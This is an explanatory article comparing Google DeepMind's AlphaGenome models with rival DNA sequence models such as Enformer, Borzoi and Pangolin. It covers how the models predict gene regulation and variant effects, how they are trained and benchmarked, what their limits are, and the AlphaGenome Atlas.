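# AlphaGenome 2 compared with the original AlphaGenome and rival DNA sequence models

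## What DNA sequence models predict and how they are tested

A DNA sequence model is a computer program that takes a DNA sequence as input and predicts which genes a cell will switch on, how strongly, and which parts of the DNA will be open to the proteins that control genes. Biologists want these predictions mainly to interpret variants, which are differences in DNA between people, often of a single letter. AlphaGenome 2, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, makes its predictions for one chosen tissue, cell type or cell state at a time. It succeeds the original AlphaGenome of 2025 (AlphaGenome 1 from here on) and competes with models from several other groups. Both versions are sequence-to-function models, meaning they learn from DNA sequences paired with laboratory measurements made on that DNA.

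### Why DNA outside genes matters

The human genome has about 3.2 billion letters, and about 98% of it does not code for protein, according to the review *Decoding Non-coding Variants*. More than 90% of the variants linked to diseases and traits in population studies lie in that non-coding part, though *From association to mechanism in complex disease genetics* puts the share at 80 to 90%. The share is so high because non-coding variants far outnumber coding ones. Any given coding variant is more likely than a non-coding one to show an association with a trait, as *Demystifying non-coding GWAS variants* explains.

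A coding variant can change a protein, and biologists can often estimate the damage from the amino acid that changes. A non-coding variant usually leaves proteins intact and instead alters regulation, which determines how much of a protein a cell makes and which cells make it. Regulation also makes a neuron different from a liver cell, since nearly all cells in a body carry the same genome. It works largely through DNA elements called promoters and enhancers. A promoter sits next to the start of a gene, where the machinery that copies the gene into RNA assembles. An enhancer increases the output of a gene that may be a million letters away or more, making physical contact when the DNA between them folds into a loop. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short patterns of letters, or motifs, in both elements.

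Whether regulatory proteins can bind DNA depends on how tightly it is packed. Cells wind their DNA around proteins called histones, forming chromatin, which is tight in some places and loose in others. Active enhancers sit in the loose, open stretches, and the set of open enhancers differs between cell types. *Network Analysis of Enhancer–Promoter Interactions Highlights Cell-Type-Specific Mechanisms of Transcriptional Regulation Variation* found that an average of 35% of enhancers were unique to one cell type, compared with under 5% of promoters.

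Any one cell type uses only a small part of the genome's regulatory elements. In *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions*, Gschwind, Mualim and colleagues (2026) mapped enhancers in 1,458 samples for ENCODE, a public project that catalogues regulatory DNA. They found about 40,000 active elements per sample, covering 0.89% of the genome. The catalogue in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* pools 203 cell types and holds about 1.03 million open elements, covering about 17% of the genome. The two counts use different criteria (Gschwind and colleagues kept only distant elements with a predicted target gene), so the ratio between them is rough. A variant inside an enhancer matters only in cells that use that enhancer, so a model has to get the cell type right as well as the sequence. Gschwind and colleagues think that enhancers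 probably contain most of the causal variants for common diseases.

### The measurements

Sequence-to-function models learn from experiments that assign a value to each position along the genome. The values of one measurement in one biological sample form a track, and each kind of measurement is a modality. The main modalities are listed below.

| Modality | Usual method | What the values record |
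|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | RNA sequencing (RNA-seq) | How much RNA the cells have copied from each stretch of DNA |
| Chromatin accessibility | ATAC-seq, DNase-seq | How easily an enzyme can reach the DNA |
| Histone marks | ChIP-seq | Which chemical tags the nearby histones carry |
| Transcription factor binding | ChIP-seq | Where one particular protein sits on the DNA |
| DNA methylation | Methylation sequencing | The share of DNA copies with a methyl group at a given site |
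| Splicing | RNA-seq | Where cells cut the RNA and which ends they join |
| Contact maps | Hi-C, Micro-C | How often two stretches of DNA touch |

Histone marks indicate the state of a region. For example, H3K4me1 and H3K27ac flank active enhancers, according to *Enhancer variants*. Methylation usually occurs at CpG sites, where a C precedes a G. In splicing, a cell removes the introns from a new RNA copy and joins the exons. A variant that disrupts a splice site can ruin the gene's product without affecting any enhancer. One reason to predict many modalities together is that different variants affect different ones. A variant that breaks an enhancer should lower accessibility and H3K27ac at the enhancer and RNA at the target gene, whereas a splicing variant may leave the chromatin tracks unchanged.

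Most existing tracks are bulk data, meaning that each measurement is an average over all the cells in a tissue sample or a dish of cultured cells. This average can hide a variant's effect on a less common cell type. For example, if a tissue is 90% cell type A and 10% cell type B, both express a gene at the same level, and a variant halves expression in B only, the bulk measurement falls by just 5%. A bulk measurement can also change because the mix of cells has changed.

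Single-cell methods tag the RNA or open DNA of each cell separately, so researchers can sort the cells into types afterwards. But one cell yields few molecules, so many genes register zero by chance. To compensate, researchers often use pseudobulk, which means adding up the measurements over all cells of one type and treating the sum as if it came from a pure sample. OneK1K, a well-known study of blood, did this. According to *Efficient and accurate mixed model association tool for single-cell eQTL analysis*, it covered 1,267,758 cells of 14 immune types from 982 people, or about 1,300 cells a person. Single-cell data also reveal elements that bulk catalogues lack. About 15% of the open elements in the developmental catalogue had no counterpart in ENCODE's, and elements from the brain and the eye were over-represented among them.

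### Scoring a variant

A model that predicts tracks from sequence can also estimate what a variant does, by making the prediction twice. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* sets out the procedure for AlphaGenome 2:

1. Predict the track from the reference sequence, the standard version of the human genome (REF).
2. Change the letter or letters in question and predict again (ALT).
3. If the variant inserts or deletes letters, shift the ALT track so that both cover the same positions.
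4. Keep only the positions that matter for the measurement, reduce each prediction to one number, and compare the two numbers.

For accessibility, the relevant positions are a window of 501 letters around the variant, or 1,201 letters for single-cell ATAC-seq. The score is a log ratio:

score = log₂ [ (sum of ALT + 1) / (sum of REF + 1) ]

Zero means no change, −1 means a halving and +1 means a doubling. The added 1 prevents division by zero and keeps the ratio from becoming extreme where there is hardly any signal. The following example uses invented numbers for one variant in two cell types.

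| | Sum of REF | Sum of ALT | Score | Larger of the two sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type A | 799 | 199 | log₂(200/800) = −2 | 799 |
| Cell type B | 3 | 1 | log₂(2/4) = −1 | 3 |

In cell type A, the variant reduces the accessibility of an active enhancer by three quarters. The score for cell type B is also fairly large, but the region was already closed there, so a fall from 3 to 1 probably means nothing. Google DeepMind therefore supplies a separate score, the larger of the two sums, which shows whether the element is active at all.

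Gene expression is scored over a gene's exons, which may lie far from the variant. The score is log(mean of ALT + 0.001) − log(mean of REF + 0.001). If the mean in cell type A falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the score with natural logarithms is about −0.29, which corresponds to a 25% drop. The gene loses less than the enhancer did, as would happen if other enhancers also activated the gene. Scores for splicing and contact maps use the absolute size of the change, so they do not show its direction. The methylation score compares only CpG sites present in both sequences, so it leaves out any site that the variant creates or destroys.

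Google DeepMind's *Quick start*, a tutorial for AlphaGenome 1, uses the example of a variant that changes A to C on chromosome 22. For this one variant, the program returns an expression score for each of 37 nearby genes in each of 667 RNA-seq tracks. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, report a score of −1.52, a predicted decrease, for one of these genes, *APOL4*, in colon tissue. People who carry the C do have lower *APOL4* expression there. The researchers then mutated the surrounding letters one at a time in the computer and predicted again after each change. The results suggest that the variant breaks a splice site, which is probably why expression falls.

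### From association to cause

To check such scores, researchers need variants with known effects, which mostly come from population studies. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) reads many people's DNA at a large number of variants and tests each variant for a statistical link with a disease or trait. When the trait is a gene's expression, a location with such a link is called an expression quantitative trait locus (eQTL). OneK1K yielded 26,597 eQTLs near the genes they affect, most with effects specific to certain cell types, according to the review *eQTL Studies*.

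A link between a variant and a disease is weak evidence that the variant causes the disease, because people inherit DNA in blocks. Nearby variants therefore tend to occur together, a correlation known as linkage disequilibrium. If one variant in a block raises the risk of a disease, its neighbours will also be associated with that disease.

Li and Zhou (2025), in *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants*, illustrate the problem using five variants, of which variants 3 and 5 are causal. Variant 4 has no effect, but it has the strongest association because it correlates with both. Picking the top variant therefore gives the wrong answer. A stepwise search does somewhat better. It selects variant 4, then looks for any remaining signal and adds variant 5, but stops without finding variant 3.

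Fine-mapping tries to identify which variants in a region are causal. Most current methods model all the variants together and give each a posterior inclusion probability (PIP), the probability that it is causal given the data and the assumptions of the model. They also report credible sets. A 95% credible set, in the newer definition that Li and Zhou favour, is the smallest group of variants that has at least a 95% probability of containing a causal variant. In their example, variant 5 has a PIP of 0.9 and is the only member of its credible set. Variants 3 and 4 share a set, and variant 4, which is not causal, has a slightly higher PIP than variant 3 (0.5 against 0.4). If two variants always occur together, no statistical method can tell which is causal, however many people are in the study.

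Real credible sets contain many more than two variants. In *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction*, Sun, Mews and colleagues (2026) fine-mapped eQTLs in the blood of 668 people. The average set held 22 variants among African American participants, 44 among non-Hispanic white participants and 53 among Caribbean Hispanic participants. The sets may be smaller in the African American group because populations of African ancestry have shorter inheritance blocks. Larger studies improve fine-mapping, but slowly. In *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues examined 48 traits and found that their credible sets explained an average of 18% of the heritability due to common variants. They predict that a study would need about 2 million people to pass 50%.

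The shortage is worse for individual cell types. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues observe in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that single-cell atlases rarely include enough donors to link variants with expression. Even with a larger cohort such as TenK10K, eQTL studies have little power for rare variants and cover few tissues. A sequence model can score each of the 22 or 53 candidates separately, so it does not depend on inheritance blocks in the same way.

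The weakness of the data still limits tests of the models. A variant with a high PIP is only putatively causal. Statistics identify it as the probable cause, but Li and Zhou stress that proving a biological mechanism takes an experiment. The choice of variants can also affect test results more than any difference between models. Among non-Hispanic white participants, Sun and colleagues compared AlphaGenome 1's scores with the measured effects of eQTLs within 3,000 letters of the start of a gene. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.11 for ordinary eQTLs, many of which are merely inherited along with a causal variant, and 0.80 for eQTLs with a PIP of at least 0.9.

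### Precision and recall

Many tests ask a model to pick out the putatively causal variants from a larger pile. The tester sets a threshold and flags every variant whose score exceeds it. Two numbers then describe the result:

precision = causal variants flagged / all variants flagged

recall = causal variants flagged / all causal variants

If 100 of 1,000 variants are causal and a strict threshold flags 50 variants, 45 of them causal, precision is 45/50 = 90% and recall is 45/100 = 45%. If a looser threshold flags 200 variants, 80 of them causal, recall rises to 80% and precision drops to 40%. Because changing the threshold can raise one measure while lowering the other, a fair comparison holds one fixed and reports the other, such as recall at 90% precision. Another option is the area under the precision–recall curve (auPRC), which summarizes the trade-off across all thresholds and equals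 1 for a perfect model.

Precision also depends on how rare the causal cases are. To test predictions of enhancer–gene links, Gschwind and colleagues assembled 10,356 element–gene pairs from experiments that had switched off or deleted the element. The gene's expression fell in 471 of them. Random guessing would therefore have a precision of about 4.5%, and a model with 50% precision would do about 11 times better. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (auROC) is the chance that a random causal variant scores higher than a random non-causal one. Random guessing gives an auROC of 0.5, however rare the causal variants are.

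### Predicting a track and predicting a change

An easier test needs no variants. Researchers withhold part of the genome during training, use the model to predict the tracks there, and compare the predictions with the measurements. Avsec and colleagues evaluated AlphaGenome 1 separately on the two tasks, with 24 evaluations of track prediction and 26 of variant effect prediction. A model has to pass the track test before anyone should trust its variant scores, but passing does little to guarantee that those scores are accurate.

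*Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) tested four models of the time on 3,259 genes in 421 people whose genomes and gene expression were both on record. The researchers inserted each person's single-letter variants into the reference sequence and ran the models on the result. Within one person, the models ranked the genes fairly well from low to high expression, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.55 for Enformer, the best of the four. For a single gene compared across the 421 people, the correlations centred close to zero for every model. Many were strongly negative, probably because the model had detected an important variant but predicted its effect in the wrong direction. Simple linear models fitted to each gene's nearby variants did much better, which shows that those variants contain usable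 information about differences in expression between people. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* reports the same errors of direction in another 839 people.

A model can predict differences in expression between genes well but fail to predict differences between people. Expression varies greatly between genes, and fairly coarse features of the sequence are enough to distinguish a highly expressed gene from a silent one. Two people's copies of the same gene may differ by only a few letters, so the model has to capture the effects of those letters. Ordinary training does little to teach these effects. If two motifs usually occur side by side and only one of them drives expression, a model can rely on the wrong one and still predict the reference genome well. The mistake shows up only when a variant breaks one motif but not the other. In *Deep-learning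 prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) point out that models trained on the reference genome are never shown two versions of the same location, which may be why they perform poorly on personal genomes.

*Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* found that training on many people's genomes improves predictions in new people for genes that were in the training data. For other genes, the models still could not predict which people would have higher expression. Newer models have improved on older ones without such training. In *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, Shen (2025) tested AlphaGenome 1 on 3,430 gene-tissue pairs. Predicted and measured expression were positively correlated across people in 2,459 pairs, compared with 1,557 for Enformer.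 The correlation was negative in the other 971, and simple models fitted to individuals' data still performed better overall.

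## From Enformer and Borzoi to the original AlphaGenome

Enformer, Google DeepMind's previous model of gene regulation, dates from 2021. It was the strongest of the four models that Huang and colleagues tried on personal genomes. It takes in about 200,000 letters of DNA and returns one value for every 128 letters. Its tracks cover accessibility, histone marks, transcription factor binding and CAGE, a method that counts RNA molecules by where they start. Borzoi, whose journal paper dates from 2025, takes in 524,288 letters and returns one value for every 32. It also predicts RNA-seq, so its output covers a gene's exons as well as its starting point and can show the effect of a variant that changes splicing. Borzoi has 7,611 human tracks and 2,608 mouse tracks.

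Both models give up detail to read longer sequences, which Avsec and colleagues attribute largely to the computation required. Transformer layers, which relate distant stretches of DNA, compare every position with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of positions. A million letters make about 1.1 trillion pairs if compared individually, but about 67 million if grouped into bins of 128. But a splice site or a transcription factor's footprint is narrower than a 32-letter bin, so a single value for the whole bin blurs it.

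Specialist models kept single-letter resolution but took shorter stretches of DNA as input. SpliceAI, from 2019, estimates how likely each letter is to be a splice site, using at most 10,000 letters of DNA. ChromBPNet predicts local chromatin accessibility, with a separate model for each cell type. Other specialists include Pangolin and DeltaSplice for splicing, Orca for contact maps and ProCapNet for the places where RNA copying starts. On their own tasks they could beat the generalists, particularly in splicing. But an accessibility model cannot reveal a splicing fault, and a short-range model cannot take account of an enhancer 50,000 letters away. SpliceAI and Pangolin also do not predict which two ends of the RNA a cell will join. Anyone with a variant of unknown effect had to run several programs and reconcile the results.

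### One million letters in, single letters out

AlphaGenome 1 was Google DeepMind's attempt to combine long input, fine resolution and many kinds of prediction in one network. Its input is 2²⁰ DNA letters (1,048,576, usually rounded to a million) and a species label (human or mouse). The input is this long so that it can include both an enhancer and the gene it regulates. Of the 471 enhancer–gene pairs that Gschwind and colleagues took from experiments, 465 fit within a million letters.

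Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, in *AlphaGenome*, the preprint of June 2025, put the network at about 450 million trainable parameters and set out its design in detail. The sequence passes through three stages:

1. **Encoder.** Convolutional layers slide small filters along the DNA and respond to short patterns such as motifs. The first filters are 15 letters wide. After each of seven rounds, the network keeps only the larger value from each pair of neighbours, which halves the length. The million letters shrink to 8,192 positions of 128 letters each, and the description of each position grows from 768 numbers to 1,536.
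2. **Transformer.** In nine successive blocks, every position draws on information from all the others. This is where an enhancer can affect the prediction for a distant gene. Alongside the sequence, the network maintains a 512 × 512 grid with one cell for each pair of 2,048-letter stretches. The grid supplies the contact maps and also influences how much weight one position gives another.
3. **Decoder.** Seven more rounds double the length each time until there is again one position per letter. At every round the decoder adds the encoder's stored output for the same resolution, which restores detail that the halving removed.

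The model therefore compares all positions with one another only at the coarse resolution and uses convolutions, which need less computation, for the single letters. To train at full length, Google DeepMind also had to split each million-letter sequence into eight chunks of about 131,000 letters and give each chunk to a separate core of its tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for machine learning. Each core also received 1,024 letters from the chunk on either side. Since the encoder's output at any position depends on only about 500 letters in each direction, this overlap makes the result nearly identical to processing the whole sequence at once. The cores exchange information in the transformer stage, so an enhancer in one chunk can still affect the predictions for a gene in another.

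The last layers, called output heads, turn the network's internal description of the DNA into tracks. For most modalities, the head takes a weighted sum of the numbers at each position and converts it into a positive value, with a separate set of weights for every track. The 11 output types are as follows.

| Output type | What it records | Human tracks | Mouse tracks | Letters per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
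| RNA-seq | RNA coverage along genes | 667 | 173 | 1 |
| CAGE | Where RNA molecules start | 546 | 188 | 1 |
| PRO-cap | Where RNA still in the making starts | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| DNase-seq | Accessibility | 305 | 67 | 1 |
| ATAC-seq | Accessibility | 167 | 18 | 1 |
| Splice sites | Whether a letter is a splice site | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Splice site usage | How often cells use the site | 734 | 180 | 1 |
| Splice junctions | Which two sites cells join, and how often | 734 | 180 | 1 |
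| Histone ChIP-seq | Histone marks | 1,116 | 183 | 128 |
| Transcription factor ChIP-seq | Protein binding | 1,617 | 127 | 128 |
| Contact maps | Which stretches of DNA touch | 28 | 8 | 2,048 |
| **Total** | | **5,930** | **1,128** | |

Nearly half of the human tracks are ChIP-seq tracks with one value per 128 letters, so "single-letter resolution" describes only part of the output. Each track has its own weights, so the list of tissues and cell types is fixed once training ends, and users cannot request a cell type that has no track. AlphaGenome 2 loosens this restriction by taking the condition as an input.

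Unlike the other heads, the splice junction head takes the network's representation of each candidate donor site (where an intron begins) and acceptor site (where it ends), then computes a score for every pairing in every tissue. A four-letter deletion in the gene *DLG1* makes cells in arterial tissue skip an exon. AlphaGenome 1 predicted lower usage of the exon's splice site, the loss of the junctions on both sides of the exon, a new junction that bypasses it, and less RNA from the exon itself. A model that predicts only splice sites would give the first of these results, and the user would have to infer the others.

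### Pretraining and distillation

The measurements come from four public collections: ENCODE, GTEx (gene expression in tissues from many donors), FANTOM5 (CAGE) and the 4D Nucleome project (contact maps). Google DeepMind averaged experiments that used the same method on the same tissue or cell type. Each GTEx track, for example, is the mean over all donors of that tissue, which removes differences between people before training. The DNA is always the reference genome. In the keynote abstract *AlphaGenome*, Kosiorek counts the training set as just two examples, one human genome and one mouse genome.

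In the first phase, pretraining, the network learns from the measurements. Each step uses 64 sequences of a million letters, shifted at random by up to 1,024 letters and, half of the time, replaced by the complementary strand. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, or loss. For RNA-seq, CAGE, PRO-cap and accessibility, the procedure divides each track into eight segments and computes, for each one:

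loss = (P − T ln P) / n − 5 Σ tᵢ ln(pᵢ / P)

Here pᵢ and tᵢ are the predicted and measured values at position i, P and T are their sums over the segment, and n is the number of positions. The first part is smallest when the predicted total equals the measured total. The second part depends only on how the signal is distributed within the segment, and is smallest when the predicted shape matches the measured one. A prediction with every peak in the right place but at half the right height gets an extra penalty only from the first part. For RNA-seq, a further term with a small weight compares how each gene's expression divides among tissues, to encourage tissue-specific predictions.

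Google DeepMind pretrained four models, each on three quarters of the genome, and reserved the remaining quarter for choosing settings and testing. It pretrained another 64 on the whole genome. A single pretraining run took about four hours on 512 TPU cores. According to the launch announcement, *AlphaGenome* (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025), this was half the computing budget of the original Enformer.

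The second phase is distillation, in which one new model, the student, is trained to reproduce the predictions of finished models, the teachers. The teachers were the 64 models trained on the whole genome. Google DeepMind put a different teacher and a copy of the student on each of 64 graphics processors (GPUs) and averaged the corrections from all of them. Over 250,000 steps, or about three days, the student approached the teachers' average prediction without all 64 having to run on every sequence. The finished student scores a variant in under a second on one NVIDIA H100, whereas a conventional ensemble would have to run every member.

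Distillation also made it possible to train on DNA sequences that no laboratory had measured. Before each training step, the procedure changed 4% of the letters at random, roughly 42,000 per sequence, and added a few short insertions, deletions and inversions. The student model was then trained to match the teacher models' predictions for the altered sequence. Variant scoring also involves altered sequences, so this training is closer to that task than training on the reference genome alone. Because the targets are the teachers' estimates, any error that all the teachers share passes to the student.

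### Tests on withheld DNA

For the 24 track tests, Google DeepMind used the pretrained models that had not been trained on the test DNA. A million-letter input can easily overlap with training data, so the team removed every test sequence whose input window overlapped one used in training. To try to make the comparisons with rival models fairer, it also trained a version of AlphaGenome 1 on the same sequences as Enformer, and for Borzoi it added output heads fitted to Borzoi's own tracks.

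AlphaGenome 1 beat the strongest outside model on 22 of the 24. Most scores are Pearson correlations (r), which resemble Spearman's but compare the values themselves instead of their ranks. Google DeepMind states its margins as a relative improvement:

relative improvement = 100 × (AlphaGenome score − rival score) / (rival score − random score)

Subtracting the random score matters for measures such as auROC, where guessing does not score zero. The results table on Hugging Face, which hosts the model, includes the following.

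| Track test | AlphaGenome 1 | Rival | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA-seq coverage, single letters (r) | 0.59 | Borzoi | 28.2% |
| RNA-seq coverage, 32-letter bins (r) | 0.78 | Borzoi | 4.6% |
| Cell-type differences in gene expression (r) | 0.57 | Borzoi | 14.7% |
| CAGE, 128-letter bins (r) | 0.71 | Enformer | −0.3% |
| Splice site classification (auPRC) | 0.79 | DeltaSplice | 1.0% |
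| Splice site usage (r) | 0.86 | DeltaSplice | 6.7% |
| Contact maps (r) | 0.79 | Orca | 6.3% |
| Contact map differences between cell types (r) | 0.42 | Orca | 42.3% |

The largest percentages need some care. Borzoi has no single-letter output, so for the first row Google DeepMind repeated each Borzoi value 32 times. When both models are compared in 32-letter bins, the margin falls to 4.6%, and AlphaGenome 1 leads Borzoi by 3 to 5% across the other modalities. The 42.3% gain over Orca is relative to a low score, and AlphaGenome 1 still reaches only 0.42.

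The third row matters most for predictions in particular cell types. It measures how well a model predicts how far a gene's expression in one tissue or cell type differs from its average across all of them. A model cannot score well merely by predicting high expression for genes that are active everywhere. AlphaGenome 1 reached 0.57, which implies about 0.50 for Borzoi, and Avsec and colleagues describe these differences as still challenging to predict.

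AlphaGenome 1 predicted the shape of the accessibility signal more accurately than ChromBPNet did, by 1.6% for ATAC-seq and 9.5% for DNase-seq. The comparison covered only the experiments that both models had in common, one for ATAC-seq and four for DNase-seq, all in cell lines.

### Tests on variants

The 26 variant tests used the distilled student. Google DeepMind chose its scoring formulas on one set of chromosomes. For most of the tests that involved no further training, it reported results on eight other chromosomes. This separation guards against choosing formulas that happen to suit the test variants. The teachers had trained on every chromosome, so the DNA surrounding the test variants was not held out, but the student never received the measured effect of any variant.

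At the preview in June 2025, AlphaGenome 1 matched or beat the best outside model on 24 of the 26 tests. By the time of publication in *Nature*, the count was 25. The change seems to come from a close result on separating causal from non-causal eQTLs without further training. In the preprint, AlphaGenome 1 is 1.1% behind Borzoi on this test. In the later table on Hugging Face it is 5.4% ahead, while the text in *Nature* describes the two models as comparable. The one remaining loss, to Pangolin on a splicing experiment, is in both the preprint and the *Nature* paper.

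| Variant test | Measure | AlphaGenome 1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| eQTL effect size | Spearman | 0.49 | 0.39 (Borzoi) |
| eQTL direction | auROC | 0.80 | 0.75 (Borzoi) |
| eQTL causality, with further training | auROC | 0.75 | 0.71 (Borzoi) |
| Disease variants deep in introns, or silent in exons | auPRC | 0.66 | 0.64 (Pangolin) |
| Disease variants near splice sites | auPRC | 0.57 | 0.55 (Pangolin) |
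| Disease variants that change an amino acid | auPRC | 0.18 | 0.16 (DeltaSplice, Pangolin) |
| Splicing experiment (MFASS) | auPRC | 0.51 | 0.54 (Pangolin) |

**Expression.** The first two tests used 17,675 combinations of variant, gene and tissue from GTEx, covering 6,208 variants with a PIP of at least 0.9. Google DeepMind quotes a 25.5% improvement over Borzoi in predicting an eQTL's direction, but that figure comes from the rise in effect-size correlation from 0.39 to 0.49. Applying the formula to the area under the curve for direction alone gives 20%.

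Much of the effect-size score also comes from getting the direction right. When Avsec and colleagues pooled all 17,675 combinations, the correlation was 0.50 with plus and minus signs and 0.10 without them. The model usually identified whether a variant raises or lowers expression, but it was poor at ranking variants by the size of their effects. For variants with large predicted effects, those scoring above 99% of common variants, the signed correlation rose to 0.73, compared with 0.61 for Borzoi.

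A user can get the direction right 90% of the time by ignoring scores below a threshold. AlphaGenome 1 then still covers 41% of the GTEx eQTLs, compared with 19% for Borzoi. This is probably the most useful improvement on expression, because it more than doubles the number of variants with a dependable prediction.

Identifying a causal variant is harder than predicting the direction of effect of one already known to be causal. For this test, the team matched causal and non-causal variants by distance from the gene, so that proximity gave no advantage. AlphaGenome 1 reached an auROC of 0.68 using only its RNA-seq score. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.75 when trained on scores from all the modalities. The chromatin and splicing scores evidently contain information that the RNA-seq score lacks.

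The same scores can suggest whether a variant linked to a disease raises or lowers a gene's activity. Google DeepMind tested this on 18,537 credible sets from GWAS, using a score threshold that gave 80% accuracy on eQTLs. In 49% of the sets, at least one variant had a confident prediction. The figure drops to 11% when each variant's score is weighted by its probability of being causal. This is a fairer estimate of how many sets were resolved, because the 49% can include sets where only a non-causal variant had a confident prediction. Both figures assume that the presumed target gene is correct. Most of the sets that AlphaGenome 1 resolved had not been resolved by the usual statistical comparison with eQTLs, and the advantage was greatest for rare variants.

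On the enhancer–gene links that Gschwind and colleagues assembled, AlphaGenome 1 scored an auPRC of 0.75 without training on the task, a relative improvement of 13% over Borzoi. Its score was within 1% of that of a model Gschwind and colleagues had trained on such links in the same cell line. Most of the gain over Borzoi came from enhancers more than 10,000 letters from the gene, though both models still underestimated the influence of very distant enhancers.

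AlphaGenome 1 won six of the seven splicing tests, some by small margins. Three of the seven used ClinVar, a public database of variants that laboratories have classified as harmful or harmless. Scores were low for variants that change an amino acid because that test was hard. Google DeepMind kept only variants that AlphaMissense, its model of protein variants, rates as likely benign, so a harmful one probably acts through something other than the protein change. About 5% of these variants were harmful, so a score of 0.18 is between three and four times as good as guessing.

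The widest margin was on rare variants in GTEx donors with abnormal splicing, where AlphaGenome 1 beat Pangolin by 59% but had an auPRC of only 0.22. Pangolin did better on MFASS, an experiment that tested more than 27,000 variants in or near 2,339 exons and recorded which ones made cells leave the exon out. Pangolin scored 0.54, AlphaGenome 1 scored 0.51, and SpliceAI and DeltaSplice both scored 0.49. MFASS places each exon in a small artificial gene, so a million letters of natural context may offer little advantage.

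**Accessibility.** These tests came from the developers of ChromBPNet and used variants associated with open chromatin, mostly in white blood cell lines from people of African and European ancestry. Across five datasets, AlphaGenome 1 predicted the effects 8% better than ChromBPNet on average. In one African-ancestry dataset, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.74, falling to 0.45 when their signs were ignored. This drop is smaller than the one for eQTLs, so the model captures some of the size of an accessibility effect as well as its direction.

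Two of the five datasets concern particular cell types: microglia, the immune cells of the brain, and smooth muscle cells from the arteries of the heart. ChromBPNet had a dedicated model for each. For AlphaGenome 1, the team had to substitute a macrophage track for the microglia and a left atrium track for the muscle cells. AlphaGenome 1 still outperformed ChromBPNet, which suggests that related cells share much of a variant's effect on accessibility. But the team chose the substitutes by comparing tracks against measured variants from the right cell type, on chromosomes set aside for such choices. Researchers studying a less well-known cell type may have no such measurements.

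A set of mutations from patients with T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia shows why it is convenient to have one model for all modalities. The mutations lie outside the gene *TAL1* or in one of its introns, and they switch the gene on when it should be off. For one mutation 7,500 letters away, which replaces a C with ACG, AlphaGenome 1 predicted more of the histone marks of an active enhancer at the mutation, fewer repressive marks near the start of *TAL1*, and higher expression of the gene. The team then used the model to test changes to the nearby letters one by one. In the normal sequence, no change within 40 letters affected the predictions for *TAL1*. In the mutated sequence, the letters that mattered formed a motif for the transcription factor MYB, which matches the mechanism already established in the laboratory. The analysis also identified a second motif nearby, whose role is unknown.

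### Which design choices mattered

Google DeepMind also retrained the model with one feature changed at a time, a procedure called ablation. The results help explain the improvements and show that the million-letter input and single-letter output matter for different things.

Training at single-base resolution gave the best results for splicing and ATAC-seq, and performance generally fell as the bins grew. Performance on histone marks and contact maps hardly changed. Variant scores were also not very sensitive to bin size, as many of them add up the signal over a whole exon or window.

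Longer input sequences improved accuracy both in training and in use. Models trained on sequences of 32,000 DNA letters or fewer did worse than those trained on a million, even when tested at the full length. The million-letter model also lost accuracy as its input shrank, though it often did about as well as a model trained for the shorter length. Users can therefore shorten the input to save time without switching models.

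Distillation with altered sequences was among the most important choices for predicting variant effects. Without the random mutations, the student's auROC for eQTL direction fell by 0.06, about as much as AlphaGenome 1's lead over Borzoi on that test. Its scores on eQTL causality and splicing fell by only 0.01 to 0.015. Distilling from even one teacher improved some variant scores, so the benefit does not come only from averaging many models. With 64 teachers, the student matched and sometimes beat an ensemble of four pretrained models.

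Training on all the modalities together generally worked better than training on one group, but the benefit depended on the task. Accessibility data alone were enough to predict variants' effects on accessibility well, whereas eQTL predictions improved when the model was trained on all the modalities. Leaving out any one group usually reduced performance only slightly, presumably because the others contain much of the same information.

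### Limits and release

Avsec and colleagues name several weaknesses. The model does not reliably capture the influence of regulatory DNA more than 100,000 letters from a gene, even though its input extends much further. It has difficulty reproducing how patterns differ between tissues and predicting variant effects that occur only under particular conditions. The training data and tests concentrate on protein-coding genes and cover only humans and mice. The team had not tested the model on personal genomes, though outside groups have since done so. The model predicts molecular effects, not diseases, which also depend on development, environment and what the gene does. Their suggested improvements include adding single-cell data, DNA methylation and estimates of each prediction's certainty.

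The June 2025 preview let researchers use the model through an online interface for non-commercial work, but they could not download it. Google DeepMind released the code and weights in January 2026, when the *Nature* paper appeared. The code has an open-source licence (Apache 2.0), but only non-commercial organisations may use the weights, and only for non-commercial work. The terms on Hugging Face apply the same limits to fine-tuned versions and also restrict training new models on AlphaGenome's predictions. The training data are also available, except for the GTEx measurements, whose licence did not allow Google DeepMind to redistribute them. Companies later gained access through Google's cloud service.

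### The AlphaGenome Atlas

Even with the weights, it is impractical to score every possible single-letter change in the genome. There are about 9 billion of these, three for each letter, and a single GPU would need about 285 years to score them at one second per variant. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), which appeared on 8 September, provides precomputed predictions. The Atlas occupies one petabyte (a million gigabytes) and holds thousands of predictions for each variant, along with the locations of more than 2,500 recurring DNA motifs. It covers only substitutions, so it does not include the *TAL1* mutation described above, which adds letters.

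To make so many predictions manageable, the Atlas also gives every variant a single number, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score. It combines predictions from AlphaGenome 1 and AlphaMissense, so coding and non-coding variants share one scale. A higher score means that a variant is more likely to cause disease, according to NIHR Exeter BRC's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026). The Atlas breaks each score down into contributions from accessibility, splicing, evolutionary conservation and other features, which add up to the total. The score does not specify a tissue or cell type, so users who need that information have to go back to the individual track predictions.

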